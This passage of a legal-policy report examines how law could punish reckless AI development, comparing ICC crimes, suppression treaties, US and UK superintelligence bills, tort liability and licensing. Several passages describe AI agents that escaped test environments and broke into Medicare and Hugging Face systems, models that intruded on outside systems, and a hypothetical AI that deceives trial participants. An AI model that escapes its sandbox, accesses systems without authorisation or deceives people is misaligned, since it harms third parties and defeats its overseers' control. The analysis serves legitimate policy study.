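Some people object that the ICC exists to try those responsible for massacres and torture, and that prosecuting executives who took a bad risk would weaken its moral force. They have a point about calling both international crimes, since most people see a difference between someone who orders a village burned and someone who takes reckless risks with a dangerous technology, even if the second person endangers far more people.

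McKinnon answers that the danger is great enough for postericide to "deeply shock the conscience of humanity", the phrase that the Statute's preamble applies to atrocities. States have also added new crimes to international law before, such as genocide, which became a treaty crime only in 1948, after the Holocaust, which existing categories did not fully describe. Creating an AI crime would be harder because states would have to agree on it before the catastrophe.

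The court may be unable to prosecute such a crime in any case. Christopher Lentz, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, argues that states should add ecocide only if they also give the court the support it needs to prosecute it. The court's budget for 2026 is just under €200 million, and at least 33 people it wants arrested are still at large. Lentz thinks states might be even less willing to cooperate over a crime that can be committed without causing any damage. An AI crime based on risk would have the same disadvantage.

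Killean cautiously supports adding ecocide, largely because doing so would declare that destroying the environment is among the worst things a person can do. Lentz accepts that such a declaration has value but doesn't think the court exists to make declarations. McKinnon herself allows that there may be good reasons not to press for postericide if it would make international criminal law even more fragile. This reason for caution is stronger now than it was in 2017, because the whole court is under American sanctions.

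## The view that states should agree by treaty to punish it in their own courts

States could punish reckless AI development without adding to the ICC's work. They would need a suppression convention, like those on hijacking and plutonium smuggling, under which national courts hold the trials. Supporters need to show only that the conduct deserves prison, which is easier than showing that it is as serious as genocide. Legislators in Washington and London took a step in this direction in September 2026, when they introduced bills that would imprison people for building superintelligence.

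### How a suppression convention works

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a good model for AI because it deals with the dangerous handling of something that also has lawful uses. The United Nations counts it among its treaties against terrorism, and both the United States and China have joined. It works in four steps:

1. The treaty defines the offence. A person commits it by intentionally possessing, using or moving nuclear material without lawful authority, in a way that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage, or is likely to.
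2. Each member state makes that conduct a crime under its own law, with penalties that reflect how grave it is.
3. Each state gives its courts jurisdiction over offences on its territory, offences by its own nationals anywhere, and suspects whom it finds on its soil and does not extradite.
4. A state that finds a suspect must either extradite him or pass the case to its own prosecutors.

Suppose a Belgian technician takes plutonium from a French laboratory without permission, stores it in a rented garage, and flies to Brazil when the police start investigating. France can try him because the offence happened there, and Belgium can because he is Belgian. Brazil has no connection with the plutonium, but it must hand him over or send the case to a Brazilian prosecutor. The offence is complete once serious harm is likely, even if nobody has fallen ill.

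The last step does not guarantee a trial. Prosecutors may drop a weak case, as they could with any other serious crime, and a government that wants to protect someone can move slowly. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, lived in Senegal from 1990 despite accusations of mass torture. Belgium eventually sued Senegal under the UN torture convention, which contains the same duty to prosecute or extradite. The International Court of Justice ruled against Senegal in 2012, and a special court in Dakar sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016. The duty took more than twenty years to produce a conviction, and did so because another state was willing to sue.

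An AI treaty would also need a way to discover offences. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws that bind private people and companies, including their nationals abroad, and it also created an organisation that inspects chemical plants. A forbidden training run can be harder to detect than missing plutonium, which sets off alarms in a well-run laboratory, because a company can start the run without changing how the data centre looks.

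### The hacking treaty that already exists

States already have a treaty of this type for case A, in which AI agents under test break into outside companies. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to criminalise unauthorised access to computers and to prosecute suspects they refuse to extradite because of the suspects' nationality.

A recent incident shows why that treaty may not help. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, so Australia would have had a clear basis for requesting help if a human hacker in San Francisco had done the same thing. But the convention covers only intentional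 access, so the breach is not an offence under it unless a person at OpenAI meant the agent to enter that system.

The convention requires members to make a company liable when a manager's lack of supervision allowed an offence for the company's benefit. However, a human acting under the company's authority must have committed the offence, so poor supervision of software is not enough.

British law goes a little further. Under a 2015 amendment to the Computer Misuse Act, a person can go to prison for an unauthorised act that creates a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the economy or national security, even if he was only reckless about the damage. But he must have known that the act was unauthorised. A manager who suspected that his AI agents might escape, but did not know they were entering anyone's system, would therefore have a good defence.

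States could close this gap without a wholly new treaty by adding a protocol to the Budapest Convention. The protocol could require members to punish anyone who recklessly runs an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers, but it would cover very little beyond case A.

### What else national prosecutors can try

Florida is testing whether the ordinary law of complicity applies to a chatbot. Its attorney general, who also brought the civil suit over ChatGPT, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The natural legal basis is Florida's rule on principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

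To convict someone of helping with a crime, a Florida jury normally has to find that they had a "conscious intent" that the crime take place. A friend who knew the gunman's plan and told him when the campus would be busiest could meet that test. If a chatbot gave the same advice, everyone at OpenAI might have been unaware of the conversation. Staff who had read it and left the account open would be at more risk of conviction, but even they would probably have been careless about the shooting rather than wanted it. An investigation can still uncover what the staff knew, which matters for civil claims and for any future offence based on recklessness.

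Prosecutors can also charge the company itself. Under American federal law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits in the course of work and at least partly for the company's benefit. This helps when an employee has committed a crime, but in most AI cases such an employee is hard to find.

The British offence of corporate manslaughter does not require that search. A company commits it if the way it organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, provided that senior management played a substantial part. The company in case C, which released a model despite internal warnings, might have committed this offence. But English courts usually treat a killer's free and deliberate choice as the cause of a death, so the company could argue that only the group caused the deaths. If convicted, the company would be fined, but its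 executives could not be liable as accomplices.

Another British approach is to punish a company for failing to prevent a crime. Under an offence in force since September 2025, a large company is guilty if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The prosecution does not have to show that any director knew. A similar offence could make AI developers liable for serious harm that they could have prevented. Parliament would have to word it differently, because the existing offence requires a fraud by a person associated with the company, and an AI agent does not count as such a person.

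The House of Lords tried a more direct approach in March 2026, when it voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. For adult users, the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. The government preferred to extend its existing regulation of online services. Such an offence is easy to apply to a product that someone has bought and tried. But it concerns what a chatbot writes, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage by running code.

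### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The sponsors' press release, published by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity".

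These definitions capture different systems. A model that outperformed people at law, medicine and mathematics but had no means of harming anyone might meet the first, and a narrow system that could design and release a deadly virus might meet the second. Case D, the training run whose leaders see a 10% chance of human extinction, fits the second definition well because that definition covers systems capable of destroying humanity.

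The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would also pause work on less extreme systems, those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the new department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. A prosecutor could prove a breach from computing records without persuading a jury that the system was superintelligent.

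The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes prison terms of up to 20 years for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. The sponsors compare these terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Press accounts suggest that the prison terms would apply to fewer people than the summary implies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* limits them to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. The Standard reports that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

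Recklessness here means knowingly risking a breach of the prohibition. An executive who knows that a training run may produce a forbidden system, and orders it anyway, could go to prison even if he hoped to stay within the law. An engineer who follows orders and has no say over the project is less likely to be prosecuted.

Some people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

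The midterm elections in November improved those odds somewhat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the ban at the top of her party's agenda. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, because pending bills lapse then. President Trump opposes sweeping controls on AI, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, more than the Democrats have.

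### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, predates the bill's introduction, so some details may have changed.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to the system's intelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes nearly the same definition from the bill that reached Parliament.

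The draft also restricts four "precursor skills", because a court could hardly wait for someone to complete such a system before applying the law. The skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. A separate clause bans work towards AI that automates AI research.

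A person commits the main offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier, or by acting with "reckless disregard" of the risk of doing either. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as making development easier. A company that deliberately trained a model to get better at hacking without human help would therefore commit the same offence as one that was openly building superintelligence. Its staff could face the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment for work that some developers would describe as improving computer security.

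The draft defines "reckless disregard" more broadly than recklessness is usually defined. It includes failing to consider a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have considered, which is negligence. English criminal law once used a similar test for criminal damage. The House of Lords, then the highest court, abandoned it in 2003 in a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop without realising that the building might burn. It is less unfair to expect frontier developers to think about the dangers of their work than to expect this of children, but life imprisonment for failing to consider a risk would still be exceptional.

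The draft also makes recklessness easier to prove. The court would presume a substantial risk if the defendant's work had led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. If he had also ignored a precaution the regulations required, that alone would establish reckless disregard unless he produced evidence to the contrary. The court would also consider whether he had failed to act on warnings or test results. An executive who ignored such warnings could not rely on experts' disagreement about the odds of extinction, because the prosecutor would never have to estimate those odds.

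Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would order the destruction of the forbidden models. Anyone partly responsible for another person's offence would also be guilty, unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. That could include a junior programmer, although a judge would have to consider the programmer's seniority when sentencing. To encourage people to report accidents, the government would have to create a scheme that reduced the fear of prosecution for those who had taken the prescribed precautions.

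The government opposes the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that ministers do not consider it the right approach, although more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

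Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. The bill was unlikely to progress that day, because bills introduced in the way Sobel chose usually come late in the Friday queue, and one objection can stop a bill that MPs have not had time to debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Sobel expects the bill to "compel the government to reckon with the threats", which it could do without becoming law.

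| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden system | Exceeds human cognition in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by defeating the army, government, intelligence services or police |
| Other forbidden work | Training or changing systems above 10^25 operations during a pause | Deliberately improving precursor skills; automating AI research |
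| State of mind for prison | Recklessness, for certain people and provisions | Intent, or "reckless disregard", which includes some negligence |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Worst penalty for a company | Loss of its authorisation to operate and forfeiture of assets | Fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, and destruction of the models |
| International aim | American policy of seeking agreements and using export controls | Duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban |

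### What a ban on a type of system would miss

Both bills punish recklessness only when it concerns building or helping to build forbidden systems, so they would not create a general crime of careless AI development.

This is an advantage in case D. The AI version of the ecocide clause would let the laboratory's leaders argue that the expected benefits outweighed the danger. Under the British draft, someone who intentionally works towards superintelligence cannot defend himself by showing that he meant to produce benefits or followed an industry code. In the reckless form of the offence, precautions count in a defendant's favour only if they aim to prevent superintelligence, so even heavy spending on learning to control a superintelligent system would not count.

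The bills cover less of the conduct in the other cases. In case A, the company is testing how well its agents can hack, which is different from training them to hack better. The British draft might apply if the test also served as training. Otherwise, the company could carelessly let its agents escape without committing the main offence, though it might breach the precautions that ministers prescribed. The American pause could cover some tests if they involved modifying a large model, but the offence would then be the modification, whether or not the agents escaped.

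In case B, a supplier knows that an armed force is committing atrocities. An ordinary targeting model could help kill thousands of people without coming close to meeting either definition of superintelligence. Similarly, the model in case C need only be good enough to help a determined group. If people directed each step of the attack, the model's skill would not even be a "precursor skill" under the British draft.

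A treaty could ban certain systems, such as superintelligence, and also make it an offence to break safety rules while testing or releasing a powerful model. Governments that found the ban too drastic could still accept the safety offence.

### From national bills to a treaty

The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements. The British draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or help convene a ministerial meeting on it every six months. Neither bill would by itself create a suppression convention. ControlAI's list of what the agreement should contain includes inspections, enforcement, and measures to make other states join. It does not expressly include a duty to create domestic crimes or to prosecute or extradite suspects, though "enforcement arrangements" could cover both.

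The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a fuller draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors large collections of AI chips. Most of its provisions cover how governments can check on one another. These checks would give prosecutors evidence, but a ban on private developers would also need national penalties to enforce it.

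Other campaigners start by defining what should be forbidden. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has called for red lines, meaning limits that no developer or government may cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The nuclear limit is mostly a commitment for governments to make. A rule against releasing self-copying systems would suit a suppression convention better, because an identifiable person decides to release a model and a court can examine what that person knew about it.

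Pearce mainly asks how states would enforce a moratorium against private companies and researchers, assuming for the sake of argument that states have agreed on one. He considers it politically improbable that they would give an international criminal court power over dangerous AI development, so he proposes borrowing two parts of the International Criminal Court's design instead.

Such a treaty could borrow two features of the Rome Statute. One is complementarity, under which an international body, in the ICC's place, would act only if national courts were unwilling or unable to. The other is the detailed duties in Part 9, which require members to arrest suspects, collect evidence and help in other ways. A single training run may use a data centre in one country, engineers in a second and a parent company in a third, so investigators in any one country could fail without the others' help.

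Pearce's comparison with the ICC is useful, but suppression conventions already provide much of what he wants. They require states to assist foreign investigators, and they don't need an international court. His version would be stronger against a government that protected its own company, because the international body could then act, but that power would also make the treaty harder to negotiate. He suggests fines like those in the EU's AI Act rather than prison, so his plan could work with or without national criminal offences.

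### Moving to a country with weaker rules

A company facing prosecution in one country might move its dangerous work to another. Pearce calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". He is particularly concerned that a company could break the rules in one place and collect the profits in another, and he doubts that any single country can review what a company does everywhere else.

The British draft leaves this loophole partly open. It creates an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. Renting a data centre abroad might not protect a company whose London staff ran the project. Moving the staff abroad too would protect it, because the draft exempts activities carried out wholly outside the country. The conventions on nuclear material and chemical weapons are stricter because they require each member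 to apply its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they work.

Jurisdiction based on nationality would reach only some developers who move abroad. British law would still cover a British researcher who moved, but Canadian law would cover her Canadian colleague only if Canada had also joined the treaty. The duty to prosecute or extradite extends the treaty's reach further, because a developer who ran a forbidden project in a lax state would risk arrest whenever he visited a member state. That risk would seriously hinder someone who needed to raise money in London and hire engineers in Paris, but it would matter little to someone content to stay at home under a friendly government.

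Member states could also make the lax state less attractive. They could bar a company from selling models it had developed in breach of the treaty, which would address Pearce's worry about profits. They could also restrict exports of advanced chips, as Sanders and Casar propose. Governments have used a similar method against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as risky. Several small states have tightened their laws to get off the lists. The method works best on countries that need access to foreign markets, so it would be more effective against a small tax haven than against a large power.

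### Would the United States and China have to join?

American and Chinese companies build many of the most capable models, and neither government looks ready to imprison its own developers for taking risks. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News. Under the American constitution, the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of voting senators must approve them, so the Democrats' new majority cannot produce one on its own. Supporters of a treaty may have to wait until Trump changes his mind or leaves office in January 2029.

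Supporters' best answer is the two countries' record on other treaties. Neither has joined the Rome Statute, but both have joined the conventions on hijacking, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Under a suppression convention, an American court could try an American suspect under an American statute, and a government that would never accept judges in The Hague might accept that.

The record of earlier treaties is less encouraging given their likely defendants. Every government regards hijackers and plutonium smugglers as enemies, so states lost nothing by promising to punish them. An AI treaty would apply to the heads of companies that the American and Chinese governments regard as national assets. If the Chinese government wanted a laboratory to continue a prohibited training run, it could refer the case to a prosecutor who would then drop it for insufficient evidence. The American government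 could do the same, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Inspections could reduce that suspicion, but both governments would have to open their most valuable data centres to outsiders.

A smaller group of states could begin without them. The British parliamentarians who wrote to the prime minister want him to build "a coalition of the willing", and Sobel would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to start talks. Such a coalition would have some power over American companies, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A treaty that covered these operations would restrict significant work, though the companies could still do the same work in California.

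The coalition could also, in theory, arrest American executives who visited, but few governments would risk it after the United States responded to the ICC's warrants with sanctions. They would have a stronger basis for prosecuting people for work done on their own territory, as they already do for other crimes. A treaty among willing states would therefore be useful mainly as a tested text that the United States and China could join later, perhaps after an accident had changed their minds.

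## The view that criminal law is the wrong instrument

Critics doubt that criminal punishment is a sensible response to careless engineering, and this objection would apply even to a treaty limited to willing states. They think that nobody can yet define the offence fairly, that prosecutors could abuse it, and that lawsuits, licences and fines would do more to make AI safe. Some of these objections apply to any criminal penalty and others only to an international one, so a person can oppose international trials and still support trials in national courts.

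### Knowing in advance what is forbidden

Under the principle of legality, a court may punish only conduct that was already a crime when the accused committed it. Article 22 of the Rome Statute sets out this rule and requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly. Article 24 rules out liability for conduct before the Statute took effect. If the law changes before the final judgment, the version more favourable to the accused applies. If states adopted a crime of reckless AI development in 2028, it could therefore not apply to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

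Passing a criminal law before the conduct occurs is not enough if people cannot tell what it prohibits. Suppose a new crime punished anyone who created a serious danger by "failing to apply adequate safeguards" to a frontier model. In June 2026, OpenAI's managers could have known that hacking agents belong in an isolated environment, because the Hiroshima code calls for secure testing, and they had set up an environment that was meant to be isolated. But they could not have looked up how many barriers it needed, or whether an improvised message board was a good enough reason to stop the test. They had also deliberately turned off some of the models' protections, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try, and there was no agreed rule on when that was acceptable.

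Developers admit that the standard is unsettled. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were "the subject of original scientific research". Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that norms of reasonable practice were still emerging two years later.

Supporters of prosecution can reply that criminal law often uses open standards. British employers commit an offence if they fail to protect the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and London's Science Museum was convicted under that wording. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint that a French criminal law was too vague. Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager, had sold products such as vitamin C that only pharmacists could sell if they counted as medicines, and French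 courts had disagreed about whether they did. The judges expected a professional to take special care and get legal advice, and an AI company can afford better advice than he could.

This reply works for flagrant conduct, such as running unmonitored hacking agents on the open internet. It is weaker for ordinary decisions about testing, because Cantoni's lawyer could have read earlier rulings on vitamins, while an AI developer's lawyer would find almost no rulings on isolating agents. The legality objection is therefore strong against an offence defined by a phrase like "adequate safeguards" and much weaker against an offence of breaking a specific, published safety rule.

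Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a version of this objection to the American superintelligence bill, which bans any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The magazine asks whether a doubling in the rate of progress, which METR recently estimated for Anthropic's models, would count as "greatly" accelerating research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems now in use.

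Vagueness and coverage of today's models are separate objections. The phrase "could lead to" is vague, but a drafter could fix that by keeping only the six listed traits. A law that plainly covers today's models may be unwise, but their developers could hardly claim they had no warning.

### Sharing a dock with war criminals

Critics of a new international crime object that trying reckless developers at the ICC could dilute the moral force of the court's other convictions. It could also make the developers' own conduct look trivial. An executive who skipped a safety test can seem guilty of only a paperwork lapse when compared with a man who had villages burned, whereas a national court would compare the executive with other negligent or reckless businessmen.

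The ICC's cases already vary considerably in gravity, however. In 2016 it sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for attacking religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu, a charge that involved no deaths. His conviction is unlikely to have made genocide seem less terrible. But al-Mahdi meant to destroy the buildings, whereas a reckless developer hopes that nothing will go wrong.

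The strength of the dilution objection depends on the danger. It is persuasive for case A, in which AI agents break into companies and nobody is injured. It is much less persuasive for case D, because knowingly taking a 10% risk of killing everyone would not look trivial beside any crime in the Statute. The objection has little force against a suppression convention, which would leave the trials to national courts.

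### Choosing whom to charge

A vague offence gives prosecutors a wide choice of defendants. If most laboratories arguably lack "adequate" safeguards, a prosecutor can charge an unpopular company and leave its competitors alone. OpenAI already makes this complaint about California's civil suit. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their own models. California could answer that OpenAI's incident was far larger, but a defendant will still suspect other motives.

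The suspicion would be worse between rival countries. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if that helped him get a trade deal with China. China detained two Canadians within days of Meng's arrest and freed them in September 2021, when she went home under an agreement with American prosecutors. The evidence against her may have been sound, but after Trump's remark few people in China would have believed it. A treaty that required states to prosecute or extradite AI executives could lead to similar disputes.

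Selective enforcement is a risk with every crime, though, and a speeding driver cannot escape a fine by showing that other drivers got away. States can reduce the risk by publishing the criteria for opening a case and having judges approve the charges before trial, as the ICC does. Critics also need to show that their alternatives would be fairer. An agency that dislikes a company can delay its licence with much less evidence than a conviction requires. The US Department of Defense, for example, did not have to prove a crime before it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Private lawsuits are less open to such abuse because the victims decide whom to sue.

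### Making developers pay

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which victims sue for compensation. They usually have to prove negligence, but "abnormally dangerous" activities carry strict liability, which means the defendant must pay however careful he was. These are uncommon activities that create large risks even when people take precautions, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil would add frontier AI development, because companies are creating powerful systems that they do not understand, and the best safeguards they know of may not be good enough.

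Weil thinks negligence is too weak a standard for AI developers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that second question itself, because it must pay for the harm even if it followed those practices. The court also does not have to decide which safeguards were adequate, a question that makes a criminal offence hard to draft. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) adds that society need not agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because the amount a company owes depends on the harm it actually causes.

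A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If its model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt it, and beyond that point it would have no financial reason to limit the disaster. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes charging developers for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Weil would divide the expected cost of that risk, $2 billion, among the victims as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

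Weil concedes that American law is an obstacle to his proposal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so they would again have to consider what the developer knew. They also distrust awards that far exceed the actual harm. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. State courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but they could not override a constitutional limit.

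His plan also depends on near misses being common. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than anything a company could insure against. If there are only ten, the damages leave the worst risks mostly uncovered.

A near miss also does not help if the victim does not sue. Slabe notes that Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the July attack but formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. That was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but it meant that no jury assessed damages for what might have happened. A public prosecutor could have brought a case without Hugging Face's cooperation if a suitable offence had existed.

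Other lawyers doubt that strict liability will or should apply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro (2026) favours strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, but admits that judges developed the rule for injuries and damaged property. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, mainly involved stolen data.

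In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan thinks that a general rule of strict liability would cover too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for that theft. He prefers negligence, with an easier path to trial when a model does something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it. The victim could then go before a jury without first identifying the specific mistake in the company's safeguards. This rule would suit the Hugging Face attack well and would not apply to the programming example.

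### Losses that never reach a courtroom

Tort law has gaps that neither version would close. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal a woman's bank password. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If a million people each lose $50, few will think a lawsuit worth the trouble. Most lawsuits settle, so courts may take years to produce a clear rule. And a lawsuit cannot stop the training run in case D, because nobody has been harmed yet.

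Compulsory insurance would act earlier than a lawsuit. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous models, and a company that could neither find affordable insurance nor hold enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy its model. The insurer would have a reason to examine the company's safeguards because its own money would be at stake. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may refuse to insure a potentially catastrophic risk that they cannot estimate. Weil's requirement also applies at deployment, which would be too late for case D unless lawmakers extended it to training.

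### Licences, audits and fines

Under a licensing scheme, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a dangerous model. A regulator could refuse permission in case D without waiting for a victim or proving what the laboratory's leaders believed. Independent auditors could check whether the company was keeping to its licence, and the regulator could change the conditions as researchers learned more. A prosecution is slower and usually begins after the conduct has taken place.

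Weil objects that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do. Nuclear regulators know how to make a power station safe, but in his view no set of rules could yet do the same for arbitrarily capable AI, short of a global ban on AI above some level of capability. A company that passes every audit might also stop looking for dangers the auditors had not thought of. That is a good reason to combine licences with liability, but a weaker reason to do without licences, since a regulator can forbid practices known to be dangerous even if it cannot guarantee that everything else is safe.

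Administrative fines suit smaller breaches. A regulator can impose one without finding a victim, and usually without proving what a particular manager knew. The EU's fines are large enough to matter to most companies. But a fine cannot recover more than the company owns, and shareholders bear the cost while the executive who took the risk may keep his job and bonus. The regulator also has to learn of the breach. Slabe cites two lawyers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

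### Opponents of an international crime only

Fewer people oppose all criminal penalties than the criticism of particular bills suggests. Reason criticises only one bill, and Weil wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, with other instruments filling the gaps. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Even this bill would not protect a developer who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

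Keeping criminal law out of AI development entirely would leave only financial measures and licensing to deal with even the worst cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation to tort law if forced to choose, and they include criminal sanctions "in egregious cases" among the ways to enforce regulation. That position is compatible with opposing a new international crime, because a national parliament can attach a prison term to a detailed safety rule and amend the rule when the technology changes, whereas amending the Rome Statute takes years and requires the agreement of many governments.

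Slabe makes the best case for keeping a national offence alongside civil claims. He argues that a conviction marks the conduct as wrong, while damages only transfer money. After a conviction, a court can also order the company to withdraw a model or rebuild its safety programme under supervision. A regulator could issue similar orders, so a prosecution mainly adds public condemnation.

Slabe proposes an offence for companies, based on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include use inside the company, so the offence would cover case A. The company would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the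 condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

"Reasonable precautions" is nearly as open-ended as "adequate safeguards", and here the company would have to prove that it met the standard. Slabe accepts this because the company holds the evidence, and he wants the trial to examine its safeguards in public. The uncertainty is also easier to tolerate when a company faces a fine than when an engineer faces prison. His proposed offence, as it stands, could not go before the ICC, which tries only individuals.

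## Whether recklessness is enough for guilt

A prosecutor at the ICC has to prove what an individual intended or knew, and a case against a reckless AI developer is very likely to fail on this point. For most crimes, the court now requires the accused to have been almost certain that the harm would follow. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard in some cases, and several scholars want one for crimes that involve AI.

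### What Article 30 requires

The general rule is Article 30 of the Rome Statute. In the text that the International Criminal Court publishes, a person is guilty, "unless otherwise provided", only if he commits the elements of the crime "with intent and knowledge". What this means depends on the element:

- For *conduct*, such as firing a gun, he must mean to do it.
- For a *consequence*, such as a death, he must either mean to cause it or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".
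- For a *circumstance*, such as the fact that the victim is a civilian, he must be aware that it exists.

Suppose a man puts a bomb on a cargo plane to claim the insurance on the freight. He would be glad if the pilot survived, but he knows she will die if the bomb goes off, so under Article 30 of the Rome Statute he intends her death.

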